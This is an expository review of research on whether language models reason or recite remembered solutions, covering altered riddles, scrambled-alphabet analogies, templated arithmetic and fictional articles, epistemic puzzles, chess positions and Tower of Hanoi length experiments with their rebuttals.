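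Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is sensible because nearly every riddle online has one. They reply that the model still isn't checking whether this riddle needs a trick. This answers the general defence well, but a model that recognises a changed word and corrects it has done some checking. To distinguish that model from one that doesn't check, researchers have to tell it that the question is correct.

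Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of simple problems in Chinese that includes 158 pairs of text problems, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the solver must say when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. The models' accuracy averaged 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. When the researchers added an instruction saying that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning, the gap shrank only to 47 points.

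The instruction helped some models more than others on the altered problems, raising o1's score from 29.9% to 41.0% but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. On the original problems, it lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because fairness was undefined.

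Their set also includes 32 text problems with no solution. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3% of these as unsolvable and o1 recognised 14%. When given the instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, o1 recognised 41% and DeepSeek-R1 11%. A model can fail on these problems because nearly every problem in its training text has a solution, even if it doesn't remember any particular puzzle.

A model might also treat a condition as a mistake even when told it is not. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found this in the chains of thought of reasoning models and named it "input distrust". In one of their puzzles, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model read this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci numbers, the answer to the classic rabbit puzzle. Another problem included a statement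 that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a model dismissed the statement as a typo.

Jang and colleagues also tried telling a model, Qwen3-32B, that there were no typos. On altered problems from a school mathematics competition, the most effective of three such hints raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%, compared with 73% on the original problems. So typo correction accounts for some of the errors. But once the user has ruled out a typo, restoring the old condition is no longer a helpful reading of the question, because the model is following the familiar pattern against its instructions.

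Two other errors don't fit the typing-error account well. If a model had treated "days" as a typo for "years", there would be no reason for its answer to claim that hungry lions die after three days. Models also make errors on puzzles that have no famous original to restore. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), the user needs a clean car and the car wash is 100 metres away. Six of seven models favoured walking, although the car has to be there, and switched to driving only when the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. They seem to have applied a common rule about short trips, which is a learned pattern but not a remembered riddle.

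The riddle pairs could provide another test of whether models are correcting apparent typos. Changing "Sunday" to "Monday" could be a slip. But another pair turns the map riddle, about something that has cities without houses and forests without trees, into one about something that has all four, and that change is too large to be accidental. If typo correction were the main cause, models should do much better on pairs that differ by many words than on pairs that differ by one.

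### What extended thinking changes

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models' responses used extended thinking, the setting that allows a long chain of thought. They switched it off only for Qwen and left the other eight models on their default settings. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to compare the altered riddle with the original. Their results therefore apply to quick answers, and a model that thinks for longer might catch the mistake.

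The evidence from 2025 on whether thinking helps is mixed. It appears to help in *PHANTOM RECALL*, but that paper compares different models. For OpenAI, it compares o3 with GPT-4o, which differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same models with thinking on and off. They used 80 questions based on ten famous puzzles, each altered to have a simple answer.

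| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Thinking made three of the four models considerably worse. To see why, the researchers scored how close in meaning each paragraph of a model's reasoning on their altered mathematics problems was to the solutions of the original and altered versions. When the final answer was wrong, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. The models often started with the right conditions and then returned to the familiar method. With only ten underlying puzzles, the exact percentages may not carry over to other puzzles, but the result shows that more thinking doesn't always make a model less likely to fall back on a remembered solution.

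Newer models may be different. The closest test of late-2026 models uses physics problems. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, changed a condition so that the usual formula no longer applied. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase when the increase is small, but logarithmic when it is large. If the concentration doubles, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct figure is 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71.

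On 46 problems with a changed condition, every frontier model tested with thinking on scored between 97% and 99%. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.0%. But thinking did not reliably help the open models. In the larger set of problems that includes the carbon dioxide example, all 16 open-model configurations scored 13 to 57 points lower when the usual formula failed, and neither thinking nor a larger model consistently narrowed the gap.

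Noticing the change was not always enough either. Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, with each problem, whether the standard formula was valid. When the model got a problem with a changed condition wrong, its answer matched the standard formula's result 52% of the time if it had called the formula valid and 53% of the time if it had called it invalid. This is hard to explain as a failure to read the question. The model may not have known a better formula, and supplying the right one did remove most of the gap. But that explanation doesn't apply to an altered riddle that requires only knowing that Monday comes after Sunday.

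The physics results make it plausible that the best late-2026 models would also get altered riddles right when they think first, but riddles, unlike physics problems, lead solvers to expect a trick. To test this directly, researchers could give these models new, unpublished altered riddles with thinking on and off, and with and without a statement that the wording is correct.

If reasoning alone raised accuracy on the altered riddles to the level of the originals, the remembered answer would be a first guess that the model can check and discard, and the recall view would be right mainly about quick answers. If accuracy stayed low until the prompt ruled out a typo, the main problem would be how models interpret their users. The recall view would have the strongest support if a model restated the changed condition correctly, was told the change was intentional, and still gave the remembered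 answer after long reasoning.

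## Whether a known method survives new symbols, stories and rules

The altered riddles kept the familiar wording and changed the condition that mattered. Other researchers have instead changed the symbols, names or story without changing the method needed to solve the puzzle, as in the shift ciphers and the renamed blocks. On both of those tests, older models' scores dropped sharply and later reasoning models' scores dropped much less. The longest-running dispute over such a test is about short strings of letters.

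### One analogy in two alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying analogy. They have no single correct answer. Someone could answer i j k e and defend it with the rule that the last letter becomes e, but researchers normally count only the more abstract answer as correct.

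In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates letter-string analogies with six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, deleting a repeated one or putting the letters back in order. GPT-3 did better than the students overall. It also did well when the analogy ran from letters to words, as in a b c → a b d; cold cool warm → ?, where the answer is "cold cool hot". They concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning that nobody had directly trained it to do so.

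The web contains letter-string puzzles and countless copies of the alphabet in its usual order, so GPT-3 might have relied on either. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. It begins with x y l k w b f z, continues with t n j r q a h v and ends with g m u o p d i c s e.

In this alphabet, the analogy above becomes x y l k → x y l w; t n j r → ?. The letter after k is now w, so the rule is still to move the last letter one place along. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. A solver that used the usual alphabet would answer t n j s. Hodel and West also doubled the step to two places, so that x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a.

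When puzzles combined the new alphabet with the wider spacing, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 undergraduates still did well. GPT-3 kept up with them only on deleting repeated letters and sorting, both of which use only letters already in the string.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, had just named such variants "counterfactual tasks" and found a similar pattern across several of them. Models did substantially worse on the unusual version of a task, with or without a chain of thought, but mostly did better than chance, which suggests that they had some of the ability being tested. Wu and colleagues also asked a separate question, called a comprehension check, to test whether the model had understood the changed rule.

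Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, applied this approach to the letter strings. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets at each level, and made two more from symbols that are not letters. Human accuracy stayed roughly level, while the GPT models' accuracy fell with the shuffled alphabets and fell sharply again with the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. But when asked only which letter came next in an invented alphabet, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time.

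### Whether the difficulty was counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who made the original claim, replied that the test measured the wrong thing. A solver has to count positions in a list to see that a letter has moved two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code.

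In one problem, which uses an invented alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the position of each letter, though nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. Since v is the 16th letter and m the 18th, GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves two places. It then replaced f, the 7th letter, with t, the 9th, and answered k w b t.

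GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code and did about as well as people when it could run code. When the researchers gave it the code tool but told it not to run any code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference between the versions. A chain of thought helped, but less than code. GPT-4 also gave the right distance between two nearby letters of the invented alphabet only 10.8% of the time, which supports the explanation that it couldn't count.

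Human-level performance on this test is not very high. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the preprint of the same reply, lists the errors GPT-4 made when using code, implying that it solved 40 of 60 problems at a spacing of one and 30 of 60 at a spacing of two. Many of the errors followed a rule that also fitted the example. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the invented alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters fits just as well. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors were of this kind, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had recorded.

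Counting is a good explanation for the problems with a spacing of two, but it is less convincing for a spacing of one, because GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter when asked. It also doesn't explain a second result, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), which used Webb and colleagues' digit matrices. These are grids of numbers with one cell missing. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 _, the missing number is 6. GPT-4 solved 81.0% of the grids when the missing cell was in the bottom right corner but only 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People solved 71.5% and 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for GPT-4 or for people.

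Moving the gap doesn't require more counting, and GPT-4 correctly located it in all nine grids used to check this. A likelier cause is that language models are trained to predict the next item in a text, and the answer is the next item only when the gap comes last.

Critics could also object that the code turned an unfamiliar letter problem into a familiar number problem. Webb and colleagues accept this description but reply that people also solve new problems by mapping them onto ones they know. The method was familiar, but GPT-4 had to work out from the prompt that the method applied and how far the letter had moved, so its solution combined a learned procedure with in-context reasoning.

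### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet test to five newer models, with 600 problems at each spacing. They ran GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and the others on their default settings.

| Model | Spacing of one | Spacing of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
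| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier research, humans scored 51.5% at a spacing of two. Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up, so GPT-5.4 apparently counted in its chain of thought. Even at low effort, it scored 89.33% at a spacing of one.

These results show that a scrambled alphabet does not defeat language models in general. A model that relied on the usual order of the letters could not get 97% of these problems right, and at a score of 99%, any gap like the one Wu and colleagues found in 2023 must be very small, at least on this task. But GLM-5.3 did worse than people at the wider spacing, so the success is limited to particular models and settings. Accuracy also can't show whether a model represents the rule internally, though other researchers have found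 circuits for abstract rules.

All 1,200 problems used one fixed alphabet. Hodel and West put the main alphabet of this test online in 2023, and problem sets built on it are also public. In 2024, Webb and colleagues checked for contamination by giving GPT-4 a second, newly shuffled alphabet, and its scores with code barely changed. Long and colleagues did not repeat that check. They also did not test the normal alphabet, so their figures cannot show whether the unfamiliar order lowered GLM-5.3's accuracy or the model would have done poorly on the analogies anyway.

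The scoring may also understate some models' ability. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, and several models did worst at correcting one wrong letter in a sequence. At a spacing of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these problems right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code failed all ten problems of this type, but each of its answers followed another rule that fitted the example. Low scores on this task can therefore reflect a different reading of the puzzle rather than a failure to apply the new alphabet. A fuller test would use a newly shuffled alphabet for each problem, include the normal alphabet for comparison, and give credit for any rule that fits.

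### New names, numbers and facts

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates with slots for the names and numbers. A problem about Ingrid buying 12 eggs could become one about Tomas buying 17, solved by the same steps. Models of the time did worse on the new versions, and many people took this as a sign that the models had memorised the originals. Later studies have used the same idea on harder material, with more complicated results.

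In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. They wrote 12 questions about each article, then made ten fictitious versions of every article with different people, places, dates and quantities. This gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 factual ones. Rules kept the invented articles coherent by requiring, for example, that the numbers of injured and dead add up to the number of casualties and that events stay in order.

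Where the correct answer changed along with the facts, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious reasoning questions. Accuracy fell less on arithmetic than on other kinds of inference, where the largest drop was 15.7 points. Six of the nine models had a statistically significant drop on arithmetic, of about 5 to 7 points. Over all types of question, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

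The models' wrong answers about the invented Apollo program were rarely true of the real one, as they often would have been if the models had simply been recalling facts. Tighidet and colleagues found this in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions, depending on the model. Recall of the stored answer therefore explains few of the errors, but it could still explain some of the successes. A model that reads about the real Apollo program can get the question right by checking its reading against what it already knows, or by answering from memory without reading carefully.

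Invented names may also lower scores because they are harder for a model to process, but whether the model already knows the answer seems to matter more. Processing difficulty should also lower scores on questions whose answer stayed the same in every version, because the model still had to read the invented article. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those questions.

The researchers also replaced only some of the facts in an article. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose towards half, then partly recovered as the article became entirely fictitious. A half-changed article conflicts more with what the model learned in training than a wholly invented one does, because it still includes familiar people and places. More reasoning didn't remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 points at both medium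 and high effort, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Muddy children and partial views

These tests all change a puzzle's surface. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, changed the surface and the structure separately, using a family of puzzles about what people know about what others know.

The best known is the muddy children puzzle. Suppose there are two children, Anna and Ben, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Anna's is muddy and Ben's is clean. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks both, in repeated rounds, whether they know if they are muddy. In the first round, Anna sees that Ben is clean, so she knows she must be muddy. Ben sees that Anna is muddy, so he can't tell whether he is too. In the second round, he knows he is clean, because Anna would have been unsure in the first round if he had been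 muddy.

If both are muddy, neither knows in the first round. Each then reasons that the other would have known at once if they had seen a clean forehead, so in the second round both know they are muddy.

For any number of children, if *k* are muddy and the father announces that at least *q* are, the muddy children learn their own state in round *k* − *q* + 1, and the clean ones learn theirs a round later. Someone who remembers this formula can answer without thinking about what any child believes.

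The formula requires that every child see all the others. Suppose that both children are muddy again, but Ben has his back to Anna. Anna sees mud on Ben and is unsure in the first round, so Ben learns that he is muddy. But Ben can't see Anna's forehead, so she learns nothing about it from his uncertainty and never finds out that she is muddy. According to the formula, she should know in round two. The only safe method is to list the possible combinations of muddy and clean children and cross out those that conflict with what the children have said.

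Gabay and colleagues wrote puzzles about ten people, one of whom the model played. Three of the seven stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men with coloured hats, and islanders with blue eyes. The four new ones are about a safety inspection, a health screening, Olympic gymnasts and a singing contest. Each story had two versions, one where everyone could see everyone else and one where each person could see only a random selection of the others. There were 100 puzzles for each of the 14 combinations, or 1,400 in total. The researchers used the same 100 sets of conditions for every story, so the classic and new puzzles had identical logic. They always asked about the first round in which the model's character could work out the answer, so "I don't know" was never correct.

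The table gives the macro F1 scores of the four models in the main analysis. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the puzzles where the answer is yes and those where it is no.

| Model | Classic stories, full view | New stories, full view | Classic stories, partial view | New stories, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
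| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With full views, a new story made almost no difference, whereas in *GSM-Symbolic* new names and numbers were enough to lower scores. With partial views, every model did far worse. Guessing between yes and no would give a score of about 0.5, so the lowest scores suggest the models often answered "I don't know".

Gabay and colleagues think the models recognised the muddy children puzzle behind the new story about gymnasts and applied its known solution. They call this pattern-based reasoning, with memorisation as its extreme case. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the researchers had only just invented the story. But if the models had derived the answers by tracking what each gymnast knew, the same procedure should have worked with partial views. Gabay and colleagues therefore consider it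 too coarse to describe success on a varied puzzle as reasoning and failure as memorisation, as researchers often do.

This explanation is plausible, but partial views also make the puzzle much longer. With full views, the formula needs one subtraction. In the partial-view puzzles, at least eight of the ten people were marked, which leaves 56 possible combinations at the start, and for each one the solver has to work out who would have known what in each round. A model that reasoned from the conditions but sometimes slipped would fail there too. Gabay and colleagues acknowledge that the task is inherently more complex, and they did not test people on it. Partial-view puzzles with only two or three people, like the one about Ben's back, would distinguish the two explanations, because the formula fails on them but the solver has little to track.

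The differences between stories are easier to interpret, because the logic was the same in each. When views were partial, GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classic ones. The classic wording may have led it to use the standard solution where it no longer applied, as happened with the altered riddles. The much smaller GPT-5-nano did better on the classics, which suggests that it needed a familiar story to make any progress. The other two models' results differed less between stories. Relying on familiar puzzles can therefore raise or lower a model's score, depending on how much the model can do without them.

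Gabay and colleagues left five more models out of the main analysis, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because they scored only 46% to 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle. The prompt required every model to answer first and explain afterwards. Under that instruction, a model that doesn't produce a chain of thought before replying can't work through the puzzle before answering, so these scores are poor evidence of how well the five models could do if they wrote out their reasoning first.

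### Chess positions far from known play

Chess allows a finer grading of unfamiliarity, because databases record which positions people have reached and how often. The rules also stay the same however strange the position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions, divided equally into three grades:

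- *Familiar positions* had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- *Near positions* came from ten random legal moves by each side and were not in the database.
- *Random positions* had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board, in arrangements that human play would almost never produce.

A chess program then measured how much each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one that loses more than 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The table shows two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings.

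| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| Near | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning showed the same decline, and all three proposed illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. Even their legal moves in the random positions were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

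Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the weak ones. Good moves may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules for moving a knight stay the same. They argue that a player who has learned the rules should not break them more often just because the position is new.

Legal moves may still be harder to find on the random boards, because the side to move can start in check and must then deal with it, whereas most natural moves in a standard opening are legal. Some of the errors were also formatting mistakes. The researchers counted answers that weren't in valid chess notation as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves across the three grades. They found the same decline when they read the moves from a second notation, so formatting alone doesn't explain it.

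Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, and its average loss fell to 12 centipawns in the familiar positions and 299 in the random ones. It wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. The loss was now 25 times as large in random positions as in familiar ones, up from 16 times, and they infer from this that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memory.

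That ratio rose largely because GPT-5 lost so little in the openings. Reasoning reduced its loss by about 40 centipawns per move in the familiar positions and about 550 in the random ones. Much of the reduction came from avoiding illegal moves, which requires checking each move against the board in the prompt. Recalling known games could help little with that on boards that no game had produced. But GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move on the random boards, so it applied the rules of chess far less reliably there than in the openings.

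## Whether reasoning holds up as puzzles get longer

A puzzle can also become larger than any a model has memorised while its rules and story stay the same. A solver with a general procedure should be able to apply it to larger cases, whereas one that has only memorised answers can't solve cases beyond them. Length is therefore a natural test of which kind of solver a model is, and Dziri and colleagues had already used it on multiplication. But a solver that knows a procedure can still fail on a long puzzle, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

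### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size *N* they could raise one piece at a time:

- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, *N* disks sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
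- In *Checker Jumping*, *N* red and *N* blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or by jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
- In *River Crossing*, *N* actors and their *N* agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World* is the stacking puzzle that Kambhampati's group had used.

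The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini in some of the tests. Each model answered each puzzle 25 times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked every move, and an answer with even one illegal move counted as wrong.

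On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as or better than models with it, and used fewer tokens. Thinking gave a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The models' thinking grew longer with the puzzle at first, but shrank near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, expecting that following a procedure would be easier than finding one, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

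Across different types of puzzle, the number of moves required did not predict difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11, making errors as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger river crossings because these are scarce on the web. This explanation fits the recall view, but they give no evidence about the training data.

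### One slip in a thousand moves

A short procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move *N* disks, the solver moves the *N* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and *N* take 2ᴺ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

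Suppose a solver knows this procedure perfectly but writes each move correctly only 99.9% of the time. The chance that it completes the ten-disk puzzle's 1,023 moves without an error is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | Whole solution correct, 99.9% of moves right | Whole solution correct, 99% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
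| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Practically zero |

Both solvers have the complete procedure at every puzzle size, but their scores fall steeply as the puzzles get longer, partly because each added disk doubles the number of moves. A collapse in whole-puzzle accuracy therefore doesn't show that a solver lacks the procedure.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a puzzle can get before a solver's chance of completing it without error falls to a given level. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, that chance falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. When *s* is one half, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the solvable puzzles ten times as long, from about 69 steps to about 693.

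Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate, though. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks around move 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, earlier than with ten. An average of one error every 50 moves would also have spoiled nearly half of its five-disk solutions, but it almost always got those right. The models must have made more errors per move on the bigger towers.

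Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, have an explanation that keeps the procedure intact. They propose that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly off, and that these small errors add up over a long text until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

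accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. As an illustration, let *c* be the number of moves and *r* be 1/40,000. Accuracy is then 92% with seven disks, 46% with eight, 14% with nine and 4% with ten.

They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, and much better than assuming that errors are independent, but failed completely in one case until they modified the task. A good fit is only indirect evidence of the mechanism, but it does show that accuracy can drop abruptly even if there is no puzzle size at which reasoning stops.

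The answer format may also have hurt performance. Apple's prompt required a list of moves, each giving a disk and two pegs, but not the disks' positions after each move. Nadgir and colleagues' equation solver did far better when it wrote the current equation after every operation than when it listed only the operations. A model that lists hundreds of moves without the positions has to reconstruct the current position from everything it has written so far.

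### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen (2025), who wrote it largely with Claude Opus, argues that the failures came from the experiment's design.

One objection is that the models ran out of room to answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and Apple had originally tested larger towers. Models also sometimes cut their answers short, in one case with the explanation that this was "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and the limit can't explain a wrong move as early as position 40.

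A weaker form of the objection is more plausible. Lawsen notes that on large towers the models tended to skip working through the positions in their thinking and go straight to the final list. That would explain why the thinking got shorter as the puzzles got longer, and could explain why the errors per move increased. On this reading, the models had enough tokens to do the work but did not use them, which is still a failure but not evidence that they lacked the procedure.

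The objection about the river crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had scored models as failing on those versions. Shojaee and colleagues now report only sizes below six, and reply that most models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable version.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the river-crossing puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair version can be solved by repeating a simple step, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, for a total of 197 crossings. The hardest version had five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work and no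 simple pattern leads to a solution. The model could therefore repeat a procedure for almost 200 moves but often failed when it had to search for a much shorter solution.

Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 mostly wrote a correct program for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for precise figures. The result is good evidence that the models had the procedure available in some form. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with solutions in many textbooks, so the result says little about whether they could have worked out the procedure themselves. Shojaee and colleagues give the availability of solutions as a reason for not allowing programs. A program for a newly invented puzzle would be more informative.

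The same familiarity affects the trial in which Apple supplied the algorithm. If a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, supplying the algorithm should make no difference, and its failures must come from carrying out the steps. To meet this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the trial with Checker Jumping, which is less well known, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, and following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can follow known steps.

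### One move at a time

If the models fail because errors accumulate over long answers, they should do better when they handle each move separately. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. For each move, they made a new call to the model with the solution strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. One very simple strategy for an even number of disks is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

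Several calls voted on each move, and a move won when it was three votes ahead of any other. The researchers discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of completing *s* steps with a lead of *k* votes is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If each step is correct with probability *p* = 0.999, a million-step run without voting would almost certainly fail, but voting with *k* = 3 raises the chance of success to about 99.9%. The system completed all the moves without an error.

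The error rate for single moves also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This is the clearest evidence that larger towers are not in themselves harder for a model, and that the error rate grew in Apple's test because models had to give the whole solution in one answer. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program split up the task and kept track of the position. They showed that a model can apply a rule a million times, which is only part of solving a puzzle.

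Without a supplied strategy, shorter answers helped much less. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. The output limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, but slips remain possible, since one wrong move at any stage still spoiled the run. The more informative test had two copies of the model take turns. The pair struggled from four disks onwards, and in most runs it made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. A solver that has the procedure and only slips would break a rule or misplace a disk. Going in circles suggests that the models had lost the plan, and the replication supports this part of Apple's finding.

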